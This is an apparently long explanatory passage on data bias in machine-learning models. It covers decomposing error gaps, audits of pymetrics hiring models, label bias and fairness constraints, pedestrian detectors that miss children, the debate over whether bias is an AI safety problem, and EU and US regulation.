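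Chest drains are another possible cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in both collections, models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung in patients without a drain. If women in the NIH data had drains less often than men, a model would miss more of their cases. Weng and colleagues conclude that the cause is specific to the data sets and still unknown. Their tests ruled out two popular explanations, so developers can avoid trying to fix the gap by recruiting more women or cropping images.

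### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

A different approach asks what kind of error the model makes, whatever fault in the data is behind it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, imagine training the same kind of model many times on different random samples of the same size. For each person, they take the majority vote of these models as the typical prediction. They then split a group's error rate into three parts:

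error rate = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias is the error that arises because the typical prediction differs from the best possible one. (This is the statistical meaning of the word, and it can occur with perfect data.) Variance is the error that arises because a model trained on one particular sample differs from the typical one. The gap between groups splits in the same way:

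gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

For the gap in the opening example, the split might look like this:

| Part of the false negative rate | Group A | Group B | Difference | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6% | 8% | 2 points | More informative features |
| Bias | 2% | 5% | 3 points | A model that suits both groups |
| Variance | 2% | 12% | 10 points | More training examples |
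| Total | 10% | 25% | 15 points | |

Here the hospital should collect more examples from group B. If most of the difference came from noise, collecting more examples would waste money, and the hospital should look for a better test instead. For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms in the full formula can have negative weights. For example, when the typical prediction is wrong, a model that predicts differently may be right, so variance lowers the error.

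Chen and colleagues tried the approach on census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%, so variance caused a good part of it. They extended the learning curves and estimated that about 4 percentage points of this gap would remain even with unlimited data, and that the gap in false positive rates, about 8 points, would hardly change.

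Chen and colleagues looked for groups with an especially large gap, to see where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. The researchers suggest that the features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help, but they had no such categories to test.

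In another experiment, on predicting deaths in intensive care, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The learning curves suggested that data from more patients would not reduce these errors, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

In practice, only the variance is easy to estimate, which researchers can do by training repeatedly on random subsets of the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that noise and bias often can't be measured directly, because nobody has the best possible model to compare with. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing two models that use the same features. The noise is the same for both, so a difference between their gaps must come from bias or variance.

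The split also assumes the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly leave biased labels out of their analysis. If the records miss a quarter of group B's cases, the "best possible model" is the one that best predicts those faulty records. A developer could reduce bias and variance to zero and still have a model that underestimates group B's risk.

### How pooled audits of pymetrics missed gaps

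All these tests start with a gap somebody has noticed, and an audit can miss a gap by averaging over too much. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each role, pymetrics trains a model that recommends some applicants, and employers usually reject the rest.

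As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Over all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the pooled results pass this test, as they had in an earlier analysis by the company's researchers.

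Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately and also required the difference to be statistically significant. Black applicants fell short at 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and the positions where they fell short received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Asian applicants fell short at 5.3%, and those positions received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

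The study's figure of about 29,000 applications is for Asian applicants. They sent 115,317 applications to positions where the models recommended them at a lower rate than the most recommended group. If the models had matched that group's rate at each position, another 29,320 of these applications would have reached the next stage, an average difference of about 25 percentage points. The corresponding figure for Black applicants is 11,513, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports the two together as 40,000. These figures are for applications that would have advanced, not for hires. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the calculation leaves out the roughly 60% of applicants who did not state their race.

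Pooling results across positions can hide such differences in two ways: opposite biases can cancel out, or positions with no gap can dilute the gap at others. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), co-author Sarah Bana gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. She says this is roughly what they found. But white applicants fell short at only four positions, so dilution was probably more important than cancellation. For example, if a model recommends 60% of both groups for nine positions, but 60% of one group and 30% of the other for a tenth, and each group has the same number of applicants at every position, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%. The 30-point gap at the tenth position becomes a 3-point gap overall.

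Medical audits can miss gaps in the same way if they compare only the usual demographic groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for other subgroups in which a model that detects enlarged hearts performed unusually well or badly. The share of cases the model found ranged from 10% to 98% across these subgroups. Among the recorded groups, the largest disparity was for Black patients, whose share was 13 percentage points above average. But searching many subgroups will produce some extreme results by chance, so an auditor should check them on new data.

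The pymetrics study shows where recommendation rates differ, but not why. Each model learned to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics's database. If the staff included few Black employees, the model may have had too few examples of them to learn from. If managers had hired unfairly in the past, "works here" was a biased proxy label for "would do this job well". The games may also measure some groups' abilities less accurately, and a model based on staff in one country may work badly for applicants in another. A feedback loop could form if people hired on a model's recommendation later serve as training examples, though the study gives no evidence that this happened.

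Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' suitability, so they could not calculate false negative rates or rule out real differences in suitability. An employer could investigate this by ignoring the model's recommendations for a small random share of applicants and later comparing how well the people it hired did the job. Supervisors judging their work should not know what the model recommended.

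## What happens when biases combine or the wrong correction is applied

A hiring or lending model can have several faults at once, and they may partly cancel out. Suppose a bank's applicants belong to two groups, A and B. Half of each group are strong applicants, of whom 90% would repay, and half are weak applicants, of whom 60% would repay, so the true repayment rate is 75% in both groups. Loan officers can tell strong applicants from weak ones in an interview, but the bank's records don't show the difference. The officers lend to everyone in group A but only to strong applicants in group B. The bank also records a sixth of group B's repaid loans as defaults, perhaps because it treats that group's late payments more strictly.

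| What the bank corrects | Recorded repayment rate, group A | Recorded repayment rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 75% |
| Labels only | 75% | 90% |
| Selection only | 75% | 63% |
| Both | 75% | 75% |

A model trained on the uncorrected records would treat the groups equally, but only by luck. Correcting either fault alone would create a gap. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) calls the effect in the second row bias reversal. In its economic model, the more biased the officers are against a group, the more the resulting algorithm favours that group. This happens only if the officers know something that is missing from the records and the bank sees outcomes only for people it approved.

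### Eight comparisons with deliberate faults

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added faults to existing data to compare them directly. They used five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images. In the training data, they either removed members of the disadvantaged group or changed some of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and ran each experiment ten times.

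The table shows the gap in true positive rate, the share of real positives that the model finds. A gap of 0.08 is 8 percentage points. The models did not receive the group as a feature, but the last column gives the AUC of a program that guessed the group from the other features.

| Data and groups | Unchanged | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Guessing the group (AUC) |
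|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, married and unmarried | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Employment, white and other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, white and Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, white and other | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Credit, over 25 and younger | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
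| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin photographs, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

The first row shows results for a logistic regression trained on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000. Removing 80% of the women had little effect, probably because well over a thousand remained. Flipping 20% of high-earning women's labels did as much damage as removing every woman.

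Wrong labels, like the hospital's unrecorded cases, raise the true probability a person must have to pass a 50% threshold. If a fifth of women's positive labels are flipped, a woman needs a true probability of 62.5%. If more than half are flipped and the model can tell who is a woman, no woman can pass. That fits the small increase in the gap from 0.52 when 80% of the positive labels are flipped to 0.55 when all of them are.

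Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise under-representation in training data, and that a group with bad labels may be better off left out altogether. Their data fit the first conclusion fairly well but give much weaker support to the second. With 20% of positive labels flipped, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the reduction was smaller than its standard deviation across runs, so a single run could easily have shown the opposite. For women in the income data, the reduction was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

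The exception was unmarried people, for whom the gap fell by 0.13 (standard deviation 0.06). About half of that fall also occurred with the original labels, so bad labels can't explain all of it.

The experiments also treat the original labels as correct. The COMPAS labels are records of reoffending, which depend on whom the police catch, and the NIH X-ray labels probably contain many errors. Some of the "unchanged" models may therefore have learned from biased labels, and the test data would not reveal it. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that they call the test sets unbiased only in the sense that they added no faults to them.

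They warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise prioritising testing over training when well-labelled data from a disadvantaged group is scarce. This makes sense if the group's cases would add little to training, which isn't always the case.

### When one group's data are enough for another

Blum and Stangl (2019) point out in *Recovering from Biased Data* that if the same rule is best for both groups, a developer can learn it from group A alone. Suppose people in group A are ill whenever a blood marker exceeds 50. If this is also true in group B, a model trained only on group A will be right about everyone in group B.

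Now suppose the cut-off in group B is 40, and a third of its ill members have a marker between 40 and 50. A model trained only on group A will miss that third. Even badly labelled data from group B would help. If the records list a fifth of its ill members as healthy, 80% of people above 40 still have the label "ill", so a model that can tell which group a person belongs to will learn the right cut-off.

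Census data seem closer to the first case. Rolf and colleagues' curves also suggested that ten times as many women would barely improve predictions of women's incomes. Face recognition is probably closer to the second, because the details that distinguish people may vary between populations. That would explain why some algorithms from Chinese developers did unusually well on East Asian faces. The evidence that under-representation matters for faces is therefore consistent with a finding that it hardly matters in census tables. A developer can check which case applies by training on group A alone and testing on well-labelled members of group B.

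### Whether the model can recognise the group

Flipped labels opened the largest gaps where other features revealed the group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain this by splitting a model's prediction into one part for each group:

P(Y* | X) = sum over groups of P(Y* | X, A) × P(A | X)

The last factor is the probability that the person belongs to each group, given the features. Subgroup separability is how easily a model can predict the person's group from those features.

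Suppose the hospital whose records miss a quarter of group B's cases treats anyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%. Some of its patients have a true risk of 60%.

| Can the model recognise the group? | Group B's share of the data | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B | Who gets treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | 60% | 45% | Group A only |
| No | 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% | Both groups |
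| No | 80% | 48% | 48% | Neither group |

In the last row the bad labels harm everybody, yet an audit of the gap between groups finds nothing wrong.

In the mislabelling experiment described earlier, Jones and colleagues found significant harm only in pairings of a data set and a characteristic where the AUC for guessing the group was above 0.9. But those six pairings all used chest X-rays, while the other five used photographs of skin or the retina. The results therefore can't separate the effect of recognising the group from the effects of other differences between the image types, such as data set size.

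Ceccon and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they varied separability within one data set. As they removed more of the features most closely related to gender from the income data, flipping labels affected the gap less. A smaller gap does not always mean less harm, though. In the employment data, flipping labels for the disadvantaged group also lowered the true positive rate for white people, which helped keep the gap small.

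### An equal-opportunity rule as a repair

During training, developers can also require a model to satisfy a fairness rule such as equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups. Such rules usually reduce accuracy, but Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity can recover the most accurate model from badly biased data.

Suppose 750 loan applicants belong to group A and 250 to group B. The best possible model approves half of each group, and 80% of its decisions are right. The records wrongly list half of group B's repayers as defaulters. Among the applicants whom the best model would approve, the records show:

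| | Recorded as repaying | Recorded as defaulting |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 75 |
| Group B | 50 | 75 |

Ordinary training refuses everyone in group B, since that reduces the recorded errors among these 125 people from 75 to 50. Under equal opportunity, refusing everyone in group B means refusing everyone in group A too. That would add 225 errors in group A and remove only 25 in group B, so training selects the best model instead. This model satisfies equal opportunity even on the faulty records. It approves 80% of recorded repayers in both groups because the wrong labels are spread at random among group B's repayers.

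In general, let b be group B's share of the population and e the best model's error rate. Let k₊ and k₋ be the shares of group B's positive and negative cases that reach the data, and v the share of those positives with a wrong label. With unlimited data, the method recovers the best model if

(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b × [(1 − e)(1 − 2v)k₊ − e × k₋] > 0

(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b × [(1 − e)k₋ − e(1 − 2v)k₊] > 0

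The first condition ensures that the best model does better than refusing everybody, and the second that it does better than approving everybody. In the example, the quantity in the first condition is 0.40, and the condition would fail only if group B made up at least three quarters of applicants. If group B is at most a third of the population and e is below 25%, both conditions hold no matter how many cases are missing or mislabelled, provided some correct ones remain. Sharma and Deshpande prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) that the method fails whenever either condition fails. They also extend the guarantee to error rates that vary from person to person.

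Other corrections fail more easily. One is to reweight group B until its share of positives matches group A's. This works when positives are only missing or only mislabelled, but not always when both faults occur. Suppose 200 of 800 people in each group are positive. In group B's records, half of the positives are labelled negative and two thirds of the negatives are missing. The records then contain 100 people labelled positive and 300 labelled negative, so the share of positives is still the correct 25%. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, even though half of the positives have the wrong label.

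Equalised odds can do worse than equal opportunity because it also requires equal false positive rates. In the loan example, the best model's measured false positive rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B, because the mislabelled repayers count as false positives. Equalised odds would therefore exclude the best model.

The guarantee for equal opportunity assumes that the groups have the same true rate of positives, that the best model is equally accurate for both, and that label errors are random. The last assumption is doubtful in medicine, where mild cases are easier to overlook. Suppose group B has 50 severe and 50 mild cases, and the records miss 40 of the mild ones. A model that finds every severe case and half the mild ones has a true positive rate of 75%, but measured against the records it finds 55 of 60 cases, or 92%. If the model also finds 75% of cases in group A, where the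 records are correct, enforcing equal opportunity would push it to find fewer of group B's cases.

### Removing information about the group

Another popular correction, fair representation learning, trains a model so that its internal features carry no information about the group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* proves that this can't both change what an ordinary model uses and be harmless if the training and test data follow the same pattern. The proof has three steps:

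1. With enough data, an ordinary model uses signs of the group only if they help to predict the training labels.
2. Removing those signs therefore makes a difference only if they help in training.
3. If the test data follow the same pattern, the signs help there too, so a model without them loses useful information.

In the earlier example, patients in two groups have the same signs on an X-ray, but the records list 40% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B as ill. If the groups are equally large, a model without group information predicts 35% for both, which fits the records worse. If the records miss some of group B's cases and its true risk is also 40%, the error for group B falls from ten points to five, but the error for group A rises from zero to five. A test on more records from the same hospital would show the loss of accuracy but not the improvement for group B.

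The experiments covered the same 11 pairings in 660 training runs. When training and test data matched, removing group information left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. When the researchers added a fault to the training data only, removal helped the disadvantaged group mainly if the fault had altered that group's images and a program could easily recognise the group. Removal did little to correct label bias or a distorted disease rate. When the group was hard to recognise, removal made the model substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because signs of the group were difficult to separate from signs of disease.

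Yang and colleagues found that removing such information left smaller gaps at other hospitals. This is compatible with the proof, which covers accuracy when training and test data match, because they measured gaps on data that differed from the training data.

The paper points out that a developer with an unbiased data set for testing the method could simply train on that data instead. But a few hundred expert-labelled cases may be enough to compare two models and still be far too few to train one.

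### Closing a gap by serving one group worse

The screening program described earlier finds 90 of 100 ill people in group A and 75 of 100 in group B. The hospital could lower the threshold for group B until the program finds 90 there too, which would also cause more false alarms. Or it could raise the threshold for group A until the program finds only 75. Either change closes the gap, but the second leaves 15 more ill people in group A undiagnosed and helps nobody in group B.

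Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They blame measuring fairness only by differences between groups, without considering how well each group does. They object that it harms people without benefiting anyone, shows too little concern for those affected and fails the aims of equality law.

This also happens outside invented examples. Jones and colleagues cite experiments on ordinary photographs in which fairness methods gave every group worse results than standard training did. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies cases where a fairness rule leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

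One reply is that helping one group sometimes requires taking something from another. If a hospital has only 100 appointments, giving more of them to group B leaves fewer for group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude such cases because they object only to losses that don't benefit the disadvantaged group. Their objection is also weaker when the better-off group's advantage is a mistake, such as approval for loans that its members can't repay.

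Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group. If the hospital required the program to find at least 85% of cases in each group, the program would have to improve for group B but not for group A. A gap of five points would remain, which a strict egalitarian might not accept. The rule also needs a limit on false positives, because a program that flagged everybody would meet any minimum. And if the records miss many of group B's cases, the program could appear to meet the minimum while missing those people.

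### Gaps that come from the model's design

Bias depends on developers' choices as well as on the data. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, rejects the belief that a model merely reflects its data. How long developers train a model can affect its accuracy for under-represented groups, and so can differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can influence the result. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker also argues that developers can repair data only if they know in advance which characteristics matter and have complete labels for them, which is rare.

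The best-known evidence concerns pruning, which deletes most of a neural network's connections so that it can run on a phone. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Deleting 95% of the connections reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. Those are relative increases, and the rates themselves give a more mixed picture:

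| Group | False positive rate, before and after | False negative rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% → 1.4% | 63% → 68% |
| Women | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19% → 27% |
| Older people | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24% → 33% |
| Younger people | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21% → 29% |

Both gaps between men and women narrowed slightly in percentage points, because the rates rose less in the group where they were already higher, while both gaps between older and younger people widened. The experiment supports Hooker's argument that a design choice can harm some groups more than others, but the 50% figure alone makes the effect on men look larger than it was.

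The bias that pruning adds seems to depend on the pruning method as well as the data. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found that pruning did the most damage to classes that were under-represented or complex, so a more balanced data set might have lost less. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks can lose up to 90% of their connections without added bias if developers choose the right method and train the network further afterwards, so the damage can change even when the data stay the same.

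Better design also has limits. Jones and Glocker point out that even a model with no error on its training data would reproduce the bias in that data.

Part of the dispute is about who is responsible for bias. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) separates this question from where bias arises, and finds that bias can arise in data collection, algorithm design and model building. A developer who had no part in collecting the celebrity photographs still decides how much of the network to delete, and can measure each group's errors before and after the deletion.

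## Whether data bias is a safety problem, and what the law requires

A developer who finds that shrinking a model makes it worse for older people can still release it. Companies and regulators are more likely to hold back a product for a fault they regard as a safety problem, so it matters whether bias counts as one. Leading AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them act, such as a model that could help build biological weapons. Silva points out in *Whose Safety?* (2026) that most of these frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm. One exception is Nvidia's, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee.

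### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

The main argument for treating bias as a safety problem is that it can injure people in foreseeable ways while average test scores hide it. Examples include oximeters that miss low oxygen and cameras that miss some pedestrians.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street scenes. Two people labelled each pedestrian's age group and sex from the pictures. The table gives the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over the detectors.

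| Group | All pictures | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. But only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, so the problem barely shows in the miss rate for everybody, which was 24.3%, 0.6 points above the adults' rate.

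Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look smaller in pictures. At the same distance, a child two thirds as tall as an adult covers less than half as much of the image. Training data with few children could have the same effect. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall would help separate the two explanations.

The evidence on skin colour is much weaker. In 2019, Wilson and colleagues reported that two general object detectors were less accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians. In the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, which newspapers quoted widely in 2023, darker-skinned pedestrians were missed more often, by 7.5 points. In the revised version, lighter-skinned pedestrians were missed more often, by 0.4 points, which is not statistically significant. Three detectors did miss lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points.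 These results come from one American collection with only 789 darker-skinned pedestrians. For a detector that misses 30% of both groups, the measured gap would have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so there could still be a small gap in either direction.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) looked at posture in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, testing eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight arms. Someone seen from the side is often crossing the road in front of the car. The study did not compare ages or skin colours, so it doesn't show whether newer detectors still miss children more often than adults.

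A missed pedestrian is a hazard, but it may not lead to an injury. A car takes many pictures a second and may also have radar or laser sensors, so it has more than one chance to detect someone. Misses in successive pictures aren't independent, though, because a child who is hard to see in one picture is usually hard to see in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of pictures would miss the child in ten pictures in a row less than once in 3,000 times. The tests also used research models, not complete driving systems, so their miss rates can't be converted into accident rates.

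Safety engineers have a routine for such faults that doesn't require agreement on what fairness means. They identify the hazard, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and then reduce the risk. For example, a carmaker could set a maximum miss rate for children, add a sensor or make the car drive more slowly near schools.

### The dispute over what AI safety covers

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, a definition that covers much work on bias. They point out that many central safety methods, such as testing models against unusual inputs, apply to small and large harms alike. They also argue that when a language model produces hate speech or bomb-making instructions, both result from what was in its training text.

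They contrast this with the view that the field is mainly about catastrophes from future systems. They cite a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that describes the AI safety problem as a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its future. Silva quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling the prospect of AI replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The physicist Max Tegmark similarly said that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. Both were ranking dangers, so their remarks don't rule out bias being a safety problem, even if it is a smaller one.

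A better objection is that fairness involves contested values. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, notes that fairness has no universally accepted definition and that a system may be unable to satisfy every fairness criterion at once, as the COMPAS dispute showed. Engineers who agree that a car should not hit a child may still disagree about which error rates a court should equalise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept part of this objection, placing questions about legitimate power, and about justice for people whom AI has harmed, largely outside AI safety.

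Unequal error and danger are also different things. Compare two of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 points |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 points |

PRNet has the smaller gap, but it misses more than twice as many children. A safety rule should therefore limit each group's error rate, much like the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. A gap still matters for safety because it shows who faces the greater risk and suggests that better performance may be possible. A gap may also be unfair without endangering anybody, as when a music app recommends duller songs to one group.

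The remaining objection is that if AI safety includes bias, work on catastrophic risks may get a smaller share of attention and money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. This assumes that funders can compare how much harm each kind of work would prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that research on existing systems is easier to assess, so a funder might favour it even if research on future systems would prevent more harm. Work on catastrophic risks would therefore be better protected under a wide definition if it kept its own budget.

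Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also favour a broad definition. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk excludes researchers with other concerns and leads people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures. Their review of 383 papers found a wide range of work on practical problems in current systems, but none of its eight types of risk is bias against groups. The two closest are noisy data, the most common type, and data whose distribution changes. Research on some of the same faults therefore counts as safety research when they make a model unreliable in general, and usually as fairness research when they affect one group. The search method may have added to this division, since the search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and could miss a fairness paper that used none of them.

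Silva's own survey has a similar limitation. Of 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, only eight mentioned race. But a language model had sorted each paper into a single category, and it was instructed to classify discrimination as ethics, and misuse and loss of control as safety. A paper about racial bias would therefore usually have counted as ethics. The survey is good evidence that the two literatures are separate, but the figure of eight partly reflects how Silva defined them.

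### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research on general-purpose AI for governments. The January 2025 edition, by 96 experts under the chairmanship of Yoshua Bengio, classed bias as a risk from malfunctions, alongside unreliability and loss of control. It listed sources of bias by stage of development:

| Stage | Source of bias | Place among the five kinds |
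|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sampling, selection | Sampling bias |
| Annotation | Labeller | Label bias |
| Curation | Historical | None, or label bias if past decisions stand in for merit |
| Pre-processing | Feature selection | None; a relevant feature is missing |
| Training | Label imbalance | Sampling bias, in the example given |
| Deployment | Contextual | Domain shift |
| Evaluation | Benchmark | Sampling bias in the test data |
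| Feedback | Feedback loop | Feedback loop |

The list has no entry for an instrument that gives different readings for one group. Bengio uses the term "measurement bias", but for choosing labels and features that stand in for something abstract, such as using test scores to represent academic potential.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped the section on bias from the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when they narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their chapter on malfunctions now covers only reliability and loss of control. They explain that the narrower scope is meant to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel, so the change is not evidence that experts had decided bias was harmless. But a government that relies on this series alone will now learn little about bias.

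### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats bias partly as a safety matter. Article 10 tells providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health and safety or their fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The Act names most of the five faults in some form:

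| Kind of bias | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Data that are "sufficiently representative", including of the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used; attention to how the data were collected and to gaps | A sample can have the right share of each group and still include ill people more often than well people |
| Measurement | Stated assumptions about what the data measure; data as free of errors as possible | No explicit duty to check an instrument against a better one for each group |
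| Label | Good practice in annotation and labelling | No explicit duty to have experts relabel a sample |
| Feedback loop | Attention to outputs that influence later inputs (Article 10); measures against biased loops in systems that keep learning after release (Article 15) | Article 15 may not cover a system that changes only when the provider issues a new version |
| Domain shift | Data that reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of intended use | Later changes, which fall under separate rules on monitoring |

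Article 10 covers test data as well as training data, so in principle it also applies to the biased ruler effect, but much depends on how regulators interpret these general duties. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticises laws and standards for emphasising representation while leaving providers to guess how much bias detection is enough. The criticism is fair, although the Act does mention labelling. A provider can show that its data contain the right share of women much more easily than it can show that the women's labels are correct, so inspectors could easily concentrate on representation, which is the less harmful problem.

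Technical standards were supposed to fill in the details, but they weren't ready in time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did so. The law firm Cooley gives these dates:

| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as those for hiring, education or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
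| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 10 and 15 therefore do not bind any provider yet. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also affects audits. Under Article 4a of the EU AI Act, providers may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as records of ethnicity, where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed a looser test, but Parliament and the member states restored the strict one. The strict test protects privacy, but it may deter some companies from collecting the data they need to compare error rates by ethnicity.

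The Act largely leaves vehicles to separate legislation on vehicle approval, so Articles 10 and 15 don't apply to them directly. A pedestrian detector that misses children is therefore a matter for vehicle regulators, who have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules. The Omnibus has now moved machinery into the same category as vehicles.

### Federal retreat and state laws in the United States

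The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 10. Its main legal tool against data bias is the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it harms one group disproportionately without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of this doctrine low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

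An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact under federal employment law. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge let older applicants proceed with a nationwide collective action claiming that Workday's hiring software disadvantaged them. But without help from an agency, applicants have to discover the disparity and pay for the analysis themselves.

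Some states have gone the other way. Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact, and required developers to document how they had checked their data for bias. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it. That December, another executive order criticised the act by name, on the grounds that it might force models to give false results, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In Illinois, a law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for race.

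Laws about effects can reach all five kinds of bias, because a claimant doesn't need to know which fault caused the gap. But they can miss a fault when selection rates look acceptable. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, Black patients made up about 12% of all patients but 17.7% of those the cost-based algorithm selected automatically. They were selected at a higher rate than white patients, so a test like the four-fifths rule would have shown no bias against them. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared how ill the patients were.
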